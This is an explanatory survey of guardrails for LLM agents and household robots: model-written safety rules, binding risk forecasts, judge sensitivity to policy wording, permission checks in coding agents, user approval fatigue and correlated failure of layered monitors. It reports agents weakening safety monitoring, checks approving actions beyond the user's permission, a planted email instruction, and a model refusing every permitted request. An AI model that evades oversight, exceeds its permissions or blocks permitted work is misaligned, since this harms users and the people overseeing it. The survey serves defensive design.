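Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, takes the policies into account when it plans. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If an untrusted email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once or approve ten separate actions. On AgentDojo, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions than the system it was built on. Endorsing the whole email is riskier, though, because a user who misses a planted instruction in it endorses that instruction too.

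### Rules written by a model

Fixed rules miss any hazard their writers didn't think of. RoboSafe instead has a vision-language model write new rules while the robot works. RoboSafe's memory starts with eight examples, each pairing an explanation of a danger with a condition that a program can check, such as whether the robot is holding a knife, fork or hammer.

When the robot proposes an action, the model lists the visible objects and their properties. The program retrieves the three most similar cases from memory, and the model uses them to reason about the scene and write conditions for it. A Python interpreter then tests the conditions and blocks the action if any indicates danger.

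A second check covers hazards that develop over time. At the start of a task, the model derives timing rules from the instruction. For example, the robot must turn the stove off within two steps of turning it on. If the robot breaks such a rule, the guardrail inserts the missing step and then lets the task continue.

The tests used three robot agents in a simulated home. GPT-4o controlled the agents, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote RoboSafe's rules. The table compares RoboSafe with AgentSpec, which uses rules written by people, and ThinkSafe, in which a model judges each action. The figures are averages over the three agents.

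| Guardrail | Unsafe instructions refused for the right reason | Unsafe instructions carried out | Safe instructions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 84.1% | 96.2% |
| AgentSpec | 25.3% | 66.2% | 91.2% |
| ThinkSafe | 86.7% | 7.6% | 24.1% |
| RoboSafe | 89.9% | 4.8% | 89.0% |

RoboSafe and ThinkSafe were almost equally good at stopping unsafe instructions, but with ThinkSafe the robot completed less than a quarter of the safe ones. RoboSafe reduced safe completions by only about seven percentage points. AgentSpec's rules interfered even less, but they let the robot carry out two-thirds of the unsafe instructions.

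These results probably overstate how well RoboSafe would handle new hazards. Its eight starting examples came from a separate part of the same benchmark as the test instructions. Some instructions also name the danger, as in "Put fork into microwave and turn it on". Refusing that order is easier than noticing a fork that someone left inside. On longer tasks with timing hazards, RoboSafe raised the share of safe plans from 10% to 37%, so most plans were still inadequate.

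RoboSafe adds new rules to its memory if they run without a software error. A rule that treats brushed steel as ceramic would also run without an error, so one mistake about a bowl's material could influence later decisions.

### Forecasts as advice and as a veto

Some guardrails use a model to predict the consequences of an agent's action. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent had no forecaster, and in the second, it could consult one but could ignore the forecast. In the third, the forecast was binding. The guardrail checked each eligible action, and if the predicted risk was too high, it blocked the action, asked the agent for a revised one and checked that too.

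Zhao and colleagues tested four agents on digital office work and simulated household tasks. In the main comparison, the same model served as both agent and forecaster. The digital tasks have a safety score from 0 to 100, which falls when the agent breaks limits on tools, data or information flow. They also have a completion score, which includes partial credit for unfinished work. For the household tasks, "safe success" is the percentage of runs in which the robot both finished the task and passed the safety checks, according to the benchmark.

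| Agent | Forecast | Digital safety | Digital completion | Household safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 76.81 | 83.63 | 22.98 |
| | Advisory | 73.40 | 84.42 | 24.22 |
| | Binding | 85.10 | 82.41 | 22.36 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | None | 69.51 | 88.07 | 20.38 |
| | Advisory | 70.12 | 88.21 | 20.00 |
| | Binding | 72.20 | 88.16 | 32.98 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | None | 64.41 | 85.69 | 28.29 |
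| | Advisory | 62.54 | 84.22 | 28.86 |
| | Binding | 74.50 | 77.26 | 21.15 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | None | 72.51 | 89.81 | 27.50 |
| | Advisory | 75.12 | 83.31 | 22.00 |
| | Binding | 78.29 | 85.15 | 26.00 |

Binding forecasts raised every agent's digital safety score, by between 2.7 and 10.1 points. GPT-5.6-Terra's safety rose by 5.8 points, but its completion fell by 4.7 points. On household tasks, only Gemini clearly improved, and GLM's rate of safe success fell from 28.29% to 21.15%.

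That fall may be partly due to chance. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the forecaster in its advisory household runs, so it received no forecasts in either of the first two arrangements. Its safe success still differed by 5.5 points between them, not much less than GLM's fall of 7.1. The results are therefore stronger evidence that binding forecasts don't reliably help household robots than that they do harm.

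The forecaster's advice had little effect because agents seldom asked for it and didn't use it well. They consulted the forecaster in 25% to 47% of digital runs and in no more than 16% of household runs. In the digital tasks, agents usually took a different action after a consultation, but at most 20% of consultations led to a recorded change from unsafe to safe. In one run, an agent consulted the forecaster about a compliance report it had prepared. The forecaster put the risk of filing the report at zero, the agent submitted it, and the benchmark recorded a violation of an access rule.

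Binding forecasts also used 6.31 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the digital baseline and 3.15 times as many as the household baseline.

Zhao and colleagues tested the forecasts by having seven models predict risks in recorded runs. Some were accurate overall but missed many of the dangerous actions, which were too rare to lower the average much. Several were much worse at detecting risks beyond the next action, although predicting further ahead is the main reason to use a forecaster.

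### Why damaged forecasts can still help

Zhao and colleagues then damaged the binding forecasts. In four versions, they removed the explanation, garbled it, or replaced it with filler or irrelevant text, but kept the forecaster's judgement of whether the action was risky. In a fifth, they reversed that judgement too, so the guardrail blocked actions predicted to be safe and allowed those predicted to be risky. They also tried replacing the forecast with a trial run of each action in a separate copy of the environment. The table gives some results for Qwen3.5-27B on digital tasks.

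| Information given to the guardrail | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 76.81 | 83.63 |
| Normal forecast | 85.10 | 82.41 |
| Normal judgement, irrelevant explanation | 88.56 | 71.92 |
| Reversed judgement and explanation | 90.13 | 13.67 |
| Trial run | 84.71 | 78.30 |

The agent was slightly safer when given an irrelevant explanation than when given a normal forecast, but it completed less of its work. Blocking the action was therefore enough to improve safety, whether or not the agent understood the danger. A proper explanation probably helped it find another way to finish the task.

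When the judgement was reversed, the guardrail blocked most harmless actions, and the agent broke few rules because it did so little. In this condition, Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents don't faithfully use the content of predictions. Their experiment supports this for the explanations, but four of the five damaged versions kept the original judgement, so it doesn't show that the predictions are worthless. The effect also varied between models. With Gemini, removing the explanation, garbling it or replacing it with irrelevant text lowered both safety and task completion. To find out how much the judgement contributes, researchers could compare it with a guardrail that blocks the same number of actions at random. If the random guardrail were equally safe and useful, the forecasts would have no benefit.

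Trial runs didn't remove all the violations either, because a step that is safe by itself can still lead to a dangerous one. Even a check that blocks actions can let a dangerous one through on a second attempt. In one household case, a robot had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the pour and advised switching off the strip, but the simulator didn't allow the robot to do that. When the robot proposed pouring again, the strip was still on, but the forecaster estimated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The robot poured the water and failed the safety check.

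### Judges and the wording of a rule

A model that judges actions needs a written policy, and its verdicts can depend on the policy's wording. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had models read records of agents' behaviour and label them safe or unsafe. They reworded the policy, had three human annotators confirm that its meaning was unchanged, and counted how many verdicts changed. Repeating an identical prompt also changed between 0.7% and 6.8% of verdicts, depending on the model, so they subtracted that rate.

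Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy usually had the largest effect. For a kitchen robot, the rule "never microwave metal, except the rack supplied with the oven" would instead mention the rack first. With DeepSeek-V3.2, this reordering changed 9.1% of verdicts beyond normal variation. Irrelevant details such as a version number changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, depending on the model.

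The judges responded to the policy's meaning. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe. But for the four small models in the main test, 18% to 43% of all changed verdicts came from clear cases in which the policy was reworded without changing its meaning.

A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better. Rewording the prompt changed no more of its verdicts than repeating the same prompt did. Clear cases still accounted for 31% of the changes, but these may be random.

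The wording of a calibrated guardrail is part of the system that engineers tested. If they add a sentence about steel bowls after an accident, the judge may also change its verdicts on glass jars, so they need to retest the old cases. Weng and colleagues studied judgements of complete records, so the effect on checks of single actions could be larger or smaller.

### Blocks without a decision

A guardrail can also stop dangerous actions because it is broken. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell when an action was authorised. They kept the action the same within each scenario and changed only the evidence of permission. For example, an employee might be allowed to issue a refund until a manager withdraws that authority.

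In one test, Jing and colleagues had the small model Qwen3.5-9B write a structured review of each request. None of the 80 forbidden actions went ahead, but in 58 of those cases the program blocked the action because it couldn't find a usable decision in the model's answer. Only 10 of the 80 lawful actions went ahead. When they forced the model to use a valid output format, it still stopped every forbidden action and allowed 71 of the lawful ones.

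*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in Claude Code. Replacing the model in Claude Code's permission check with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 reduced the number of forbidden actions the check missed from 10 of 24 to 1. However, the new model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the check's second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

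Blocking an action when a check malfunctions is usually the safer default, but it makes a broken check look like a strict one. Engineers need to record failed reviews separately from rejections and measure how many permitted actions get through. Adding a second reviewer can also block permitted actions. In another of Jing and colleagues' tests, a second reviewer caught the first reviewer's only wrong approval but rejected 171 lawful requests that the first had allowed.

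### Asking the user to approve

A guardrail can ask the user, rather than a model, to approve each risky action. This treats a hazard like an ambiguous request. Experience with coding agents suggests that people are poor at screening actions this way. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concerned safe commands, so the approval rate doesn't by itself show that users were careless.

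Anthropic's study with staged dangerous commands is better evidence. The paid testers rejected the command in 13.6% of sessions, compared with 89% for the automatic check. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They caught only six commands that the automatic check missed. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, who might be more careful.

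In a sample of real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

People seem more willing to object when asked about what they want. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The difference fits the idea that users can judge whether a plan matches their wishes more easily than whether a command is dangerous, though plans may also contain more to object to.

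Frequent prompts also lead users to remove the protection. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff using Codex, the company's coding agent, had allowed every command beginning with "python". Such a command can run almost any program. Making an agent ask more questions may therefore reduce a designer's control over hazards.

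OpenAI's alternative is to let the coding agent work freely inside a sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network, and have a second agent review any action that would go outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review, each of which would have interrupted someone under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven. The coding agent found a safer route after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

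The reviewer missed 9.7% of artificial cases in which the agent went further than it should have, and it doesn't detect harmful actions inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees. ABC News reported in October 2026 that, according to OpenAI, agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

Anthropic also designed its check never to approve some actions, such as sending a user's code or secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take such an action has to run the command personally or leave automatic mode, which is harder to do by reflex than clicking "approve".

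### Limits the user never stated

It can be clear what an action will do but unclear whether the user would allow it. When Anthropic launched Claude Code's automatic permission check, it warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the check might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous. Yang and colleagues measured this problem in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, using 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The products' checks approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that the benchmark counted as exceeding the user's permission.

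Of these 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor the information the agent had gathered. A user might ask the agent to delete old files from certain experiments without telling it to leave colleagues' files alone. Data on who owns each file doesn't help unless the check also includes the rule against deleting colleagues' files.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which files, jobs or services the agent could change. When the checks reviewed the same actions again, they missed 8% to 26% instead of 67% to 92%. They also blocked fewer permitted actions, with Claude Code's rate falling from 42% to 2%. Supplying the missing information reduced both kinds of error, whereas a stricter threshold usually reduces one by increasing the other.

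The agents also did better when Yang and colleagues repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, and none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. Many errors that look like failures to detect a hazard may therefore begin as ambiguity about the limits, and one question at the start, such as "only your own files?", could prevent them. Yang and colleagues didn't test such questions. They took the limits from the benchmark's answers, so the limits were always complete and correct, but a hurried user's reply may not be. The benchmark also leaves permissions vague on purpose, so its error rates are probably higher than those in ordinary use.

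Codex's check sometimes approved forbidden actions even when the limits were clear. It rates how well the user's request authorises an action and, separately, how risky the action is. In one run with the limits stated, it rated authorisation as low for 76 of the 84 forbidden actions. It blocked all 46 of those that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk. Its explanations for 15 of the 16 approvals mentioned that the action was reversible or limited in scale. The check approved these actions because the risk seemed modest, despite having rated their authorisation as low.

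## Combining a hazard filter with a choice set

A check that weighs permission against danger can let a good result on one offset a bad result on the other. A hybrid design avoids this by first filtering out the dangerous options, then using a calibrated choice set to interpret the request among those that remain.

Adding a hazard filter fixes the problem in the earlier three-bowl example, where a cutoff of 0.15 kept the metal bowl, at a confidence of 0.20, along with the ceramic and plastic ones. If the filter removes the metal bowl, the same cutoff leaves the other two, and the robot sensibly asks which one the user wants.

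But the filter makes mistakes too. It can keep a dangerous option, or it can remove a safe one that the user wanted.

### The order of filtering and calibration

Suppose engineers calibrate the choice set first, so that it contains the intended option in at least 1 − ε of requests, and add the filter afterwards. Let β be the share of requests in which the filter wrongly removes the intended option. The final set lacks that option only if the cutoff excluded it or the filter removed it, so by Boole's inequality

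P(intended option is missing) ≤ ε + β

The guarantee therefore falls from 1 − ε to 1 − ε − β. With an error budget of ε = 10% and a filter that wrongly removes the intended bowl in β = 3% of requests, the set contains the intended bowl in at least 87% of requests instead of 90%. The filter doesn't reduce coverage if the cutoff would have excluded the same bowls anyway.

The engineers can instead install the filter first and calibrate on the options it leaves. They run it on every past case, discard the cases in which it removed the correct option and set the cutoff from the rest. If they finish tuning the filter before this step, the remaining cases resemble new requests whose intended option survives the filter, so

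P(intended option is in the set | the filter keeps it) ≥ 1 − ε

Over all requests, the guarantee is then (1 − ε)(1 − β). The table gives the guaranteed minimums for a 10% budget.

| Filter wrongly removes the intended option | Calibrated first: all requests | Filtered first: requests that remain | Filtered first: all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 90% | 89.1% |
| 3% | 87% | 90% | 87.3% |
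| 10% | 80% | 90% | 81% |

Over all requests, the order makes little difference, because no cutoff can restore an option that the filter has deleted. The 90% in the third column is also of limited use, because it applies only when the filter has kept the option the user wanted, and the robot can't determine that when a request arrives.

Engineers who want 90% over all requests can count each wrongful removal as an ordinary miss. With 400 calibration cases, a 10% budget allows 39 misses. If the filter removed the right option in 12 cases, the cutoff may exclude it in only 27 more, so the engineers have to lower the cutoff, which makes the robot ask more questions. If the filter removed the right option in 40 cases, no cutoff can meet the budget.

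This method pools the filter's wrongful removals with misreadings of the user's intent but excludes hazards. Engineers should also exclude requests for something truly dangerous. If the user wanted the metal bowl, for example, the filter was right to remove it, and counting the removal as a miss would lower the cutoff for no benefit.

### Empty sets and forced choices

Filtering first can hide what the user wanted. Suppose the model assigns confidences of 0.70 to the metal bowl, 0.25 to the ceramic one and 0.05 to the plastic one, perhaps because this user nearly always picks metal. The filter removes metal, and the program rescales the other two confidences to sum to 1, which raises ceramic to 0.83 and plastic to 0.17. With a cutoff of 0.35, only ceramic remains, so the robot uses it without asking, although the model originally gave it a one-in-four chance of being the right bowl.

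If the program applies the same cutoff to the original confidences, only metal passes. The filter then removes metal, leaving the set empty. This result is better because the robot now has a reason to stop.

The robot's next step should depend on why the set is empty. In this example, a safe bowl is available, so the robot can say that it won't microwave the metal one and ask whether to use the ceramic one. If the filter has removed every bowl on the counter, the robot should decline, name the hazard and ask for another container. If the set was already empty before filtering because the robot wasn't confident enough in any option, it should ask what the user meant. In the conformal method that Derner tested, an empty set also leads to a question.

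An agent in a kitchen can safely decline to act, because a microwave that never starts does no harm. Some shields avoid empty sets by judging each action relative to the safest one available. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) instead applies the same limit to every action, even though the agent may sometimes get stuck. If the counter held only metal bowls, a relative rule would let the agent microwave whichever one seemed least dangerous, unless its list of actions included doing nothing.

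A single remaining option is harder to interpret. The user may have already ruled out metal, and a question would then be a nuisance. But if the filter removed an option the model considered likely, the user may well have wanted it. The program can help distinguish these cases by recording how much confidence the filter removed, which was 0.20 in the original example and 0.70 in the later one. A designer might let the robot act without asking only if that figure is below 0.30, though this limit would also need testing.

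If an action is easy to reverse, it may be enough for the robot to announce its choice, for example by saying "I'm using the ceramic bowl because the steel one can't go in the microwave." The announcement can also expose the filter's mistakes. If the robot says it ruled out a bowl because it looks like steel, a user who thinks the bowl is ceramic can object. The robot should then check the bowl again instead of overriding the filter, because the user may be mistaken.

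If the user wants the dangerous option, the robot should say that it won't take that option and offer the others. The filter has to run again after any reply, because under KnowNo's rules a person can supply an action that wasn't on the list. A filter that checked only the original list would miss a reply such as "use the metal one".

### Two layers that fail together

Suppose the planner misses 2% of hazards and the filter misses 1%. If their errors are independent, both miss the same hazard 0.02% of the time, or two in 10,000. If the errors share a cause, the figure can be as high as 1%, or 100 in 10,000, because the planner may miss every hazard that the filter misses.

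The usual argument for layered protection relies on the lower figure. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same kind of arithmetic to AI safety techniques. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 1% of the time.

Industrial safety engineers use the term common-cause failure when a single cause disables several components. A chemical plant might have two pressure sensors, either of which can shut a valve. If both connect to the same blocked pipe, neither detects rising pressure, so the second adds no protection. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, includes a method for estimating the beta factor, the fraction of failures that affect more than one component because of a shared cause. According to *The importance of considering common cause with redundant systems*, a blog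 post by the functional-safety company exida, the standard lists values of 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics and 1% to 10% for field equipment.

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which discusses protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, separates the shared cause from the rest of each layer's failures. The combined failure rate is then

P(both fail) = q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q₁ × q₂

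where q_cc is the chance that a shared cause defeats both layers, and q₁ and q₂ are their chances of failing when it doesn't. If a tenth of the filter's misses come from a cause that also defeats the planner, q_cc is 0.1% and the two layers together miss about 0.12% of hazards. That is six times the figure for independent errors, and about 85% of it comes from the shared cause.

Failures with a shared cause can also be more common than engineers expect. *Common cause failures in safety-instrumented systems* reports higher beta factors than many existing sources, based on a review of about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six petroleum facilities. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, provide checklists for particular types of equipment, based on operating experience. Robot designers have no comparable record of how often planners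 and filters fail together.

### Shared cameras and shared models

If a hazard filter uses the planner's camera, far more than a tenth of its failures could coincide with the planner's. Glare may make a steel bowl look glazed, so that the planner identifies it as ceramic and the filter lets it through. If one language model does both jobs with different prompts, any incorrect information it has learned about cookware affects both. Still, when Zhao and colleagues paired an agent with a forecaster built on a different model, the trade-off between safety and task completion remained.

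Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks on software agents fail together. The checks were four language-model judges and a set of 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text. Of the 1,119 labelled actions, 560 were dangerous enough to block.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both if independent | Missed by both in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
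| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

About half of the dangerous actions that one judge missed were also missed by a second judge. Choosing judges from different companies had no clear advantage. When Yang added the rules to any three of the judges, the rules stopped between 17 and 28 dangerous actions that all three judges had missed. Adding a fourth judge instead stopped between 0 and 13.

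A check's accuracy on its own poorly predicted how much it would add to other checks. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's misses from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that three judges together had missed.

These results support pairing a model with a different kind of check, but they don't establish that the errors are independent. Yang found no detectable link between the rules' misses and the judges', but had too little data to rule one out. The test also didn't include an attacker who adapted to the rules. The rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in an unfamiliar collection, which mostly involved cloud services and software infrastructure. Even an independent layer with that miss rate would let through about half of the dangerous actions its partner misses.

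The measured miss rate also depends on how a designer counts questions to a human. One judge often referred dangerous actions to a human instead of blocking them. Yang found that it missed 1.4% of dangerous actions when referrals counted as catches and 9.8% when they didn't.

Models that share no parts can still fail together, because some hazards are hard for all of them to recognise. Yang attributed between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint failures to this difficulty, depending on the method, and concluded that the data couldn't determine the true share. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. A replication with 48 versions written by coding agents also found substantial shared failure. Across many pairs of models, errors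 become more correlated as the models become more capable, so upgrading both the planner and the filter could make each more accurate but less independent of the other.

Layers are less likely to fail together if they measure different physical quantities or use different technologies, signal paths or power sources, according to *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*. For example, glare would not affect a metal detector in the robot's gripper. But the detector and the camera might both miss a thin gold rim on a china bowl, so engineers still have to test the two together.

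The designer would need about 15,000 hazard cases with no joint misses to show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 0.02%. Strong dependence between the two layers' errors is much easier to detect. In 1,000 staged hazards, a filter with a 1% miss rate misses about ten. If the errors are independent, the planner will probably catch all ten, so three or four joint misses would be a clear sign of dependence. Without such a test, the designer can count on only the better layer's 1% miss rate.

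### A checker with too narrow a scope

An independent checker adds little if it checks for the wrong hazards. Derner tested an agent that wrote its plans as robot commands, with and without a static checker. The checker was an ordinary program that rejected any plan breaking a numerical safety limit or using a skill or location the robot didn't have. The agent executed three of the 852 unsafe instructions both with and without the checker. With the checker, the mean loss on household instructions rose slightly, from 0.816 to 0.828, and the loss for the other robots stayed at 0.364.

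Two of the three unsafe instructions were for household tasks, and the household safety rules contain no numerical limits. A plan to microwave a metal bowl uses a real appliance and a valid command, so the checker has no basis for rejecting it.

The comparison is also a weak test of checkers in general, because even a perfect one could have prevented only three unsafe executions. A factory robot with limits on speed, payload and torque might benefit more from a checker, especially if its planner often exceeded those limits.

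It is easy to underestimate how much a narrow scope limits a checker. Suppose the planner misses 2% of hazards, and the checker catches 99% of the hazards it is designed to detect. If only a tenth of the hazards the planner misses are of that kind, the two together still miss 1.8% of all hazards. An engineer who multiplied the two miss rates, 2% and 1%, would expect 0.02%, about a ninetieth of the actual rate.

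### Systems that combine shields and uncertainty

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, argue that shields and uncertainty estimates suit different failures. A shield doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, so it still works when that confidence is misplaced, but someone has to specify the hazards in advance. Uncertainty estimates can help with errors that are hard to specify, such as a wrong answer. Lin and colleagues suggest using a shield to limit the worst damage and an uncertainty estimate to decide when the agent should ask, hand over or stop.

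A survey with a core of 120 papers found little work on combining a hazard filter with a choice set. However, its search concentrated on language models, and it acknowledges that differences in terminology may have excluded older work on planning under uncertainty. Work on robot control may be missing for the same reason, and several systems in that field combine calibration with a safety check.

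*CoCoNav* (2026) describes a robot that moves through crowds, checks its main plan and a contingency plan against calibrated error bounds, and brakes if neither passes. Imposing such bounds directly on the planner can leave it with no feasible plan when the bounds are wide. CoCoNav's long-run limit on how often the robot comes too close to something also accounts for moments when the robot has no certified action.

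*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes a system closer to the hybrid. A learned model ranks actions with calibrated scores, and a separate shield for each type of robot checks them. If the actions fail the check, the system uses a series of fallbacks. The evaluation tests the whole combination rather than each part separately, which is the right approach if the parts may fail together. The bottle-handling robot in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* also has a fallback controller, which takes over when the predicted chance of a spill reaches the calibrated threshold.

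These systems calibrate predictions about the physical world rather than user intent. They show that a calibrated safety check can work alongside a planner, but they don't test whether filtering makes a robot's clarifying questions better or worse.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* also notes that, on longer tasks, its calibration may not hold once the shield starts blocking actions. The calibration cases come from an agent that chooses actions at random without a shield, and a shielded agent reaches different situations. For a single request, engineers can avoid this problem by running the filter on the calibration cases. For a twenty-step recipe, they would need to let the robot cook with the filter on, collect new cases from those runs and calibrate again.
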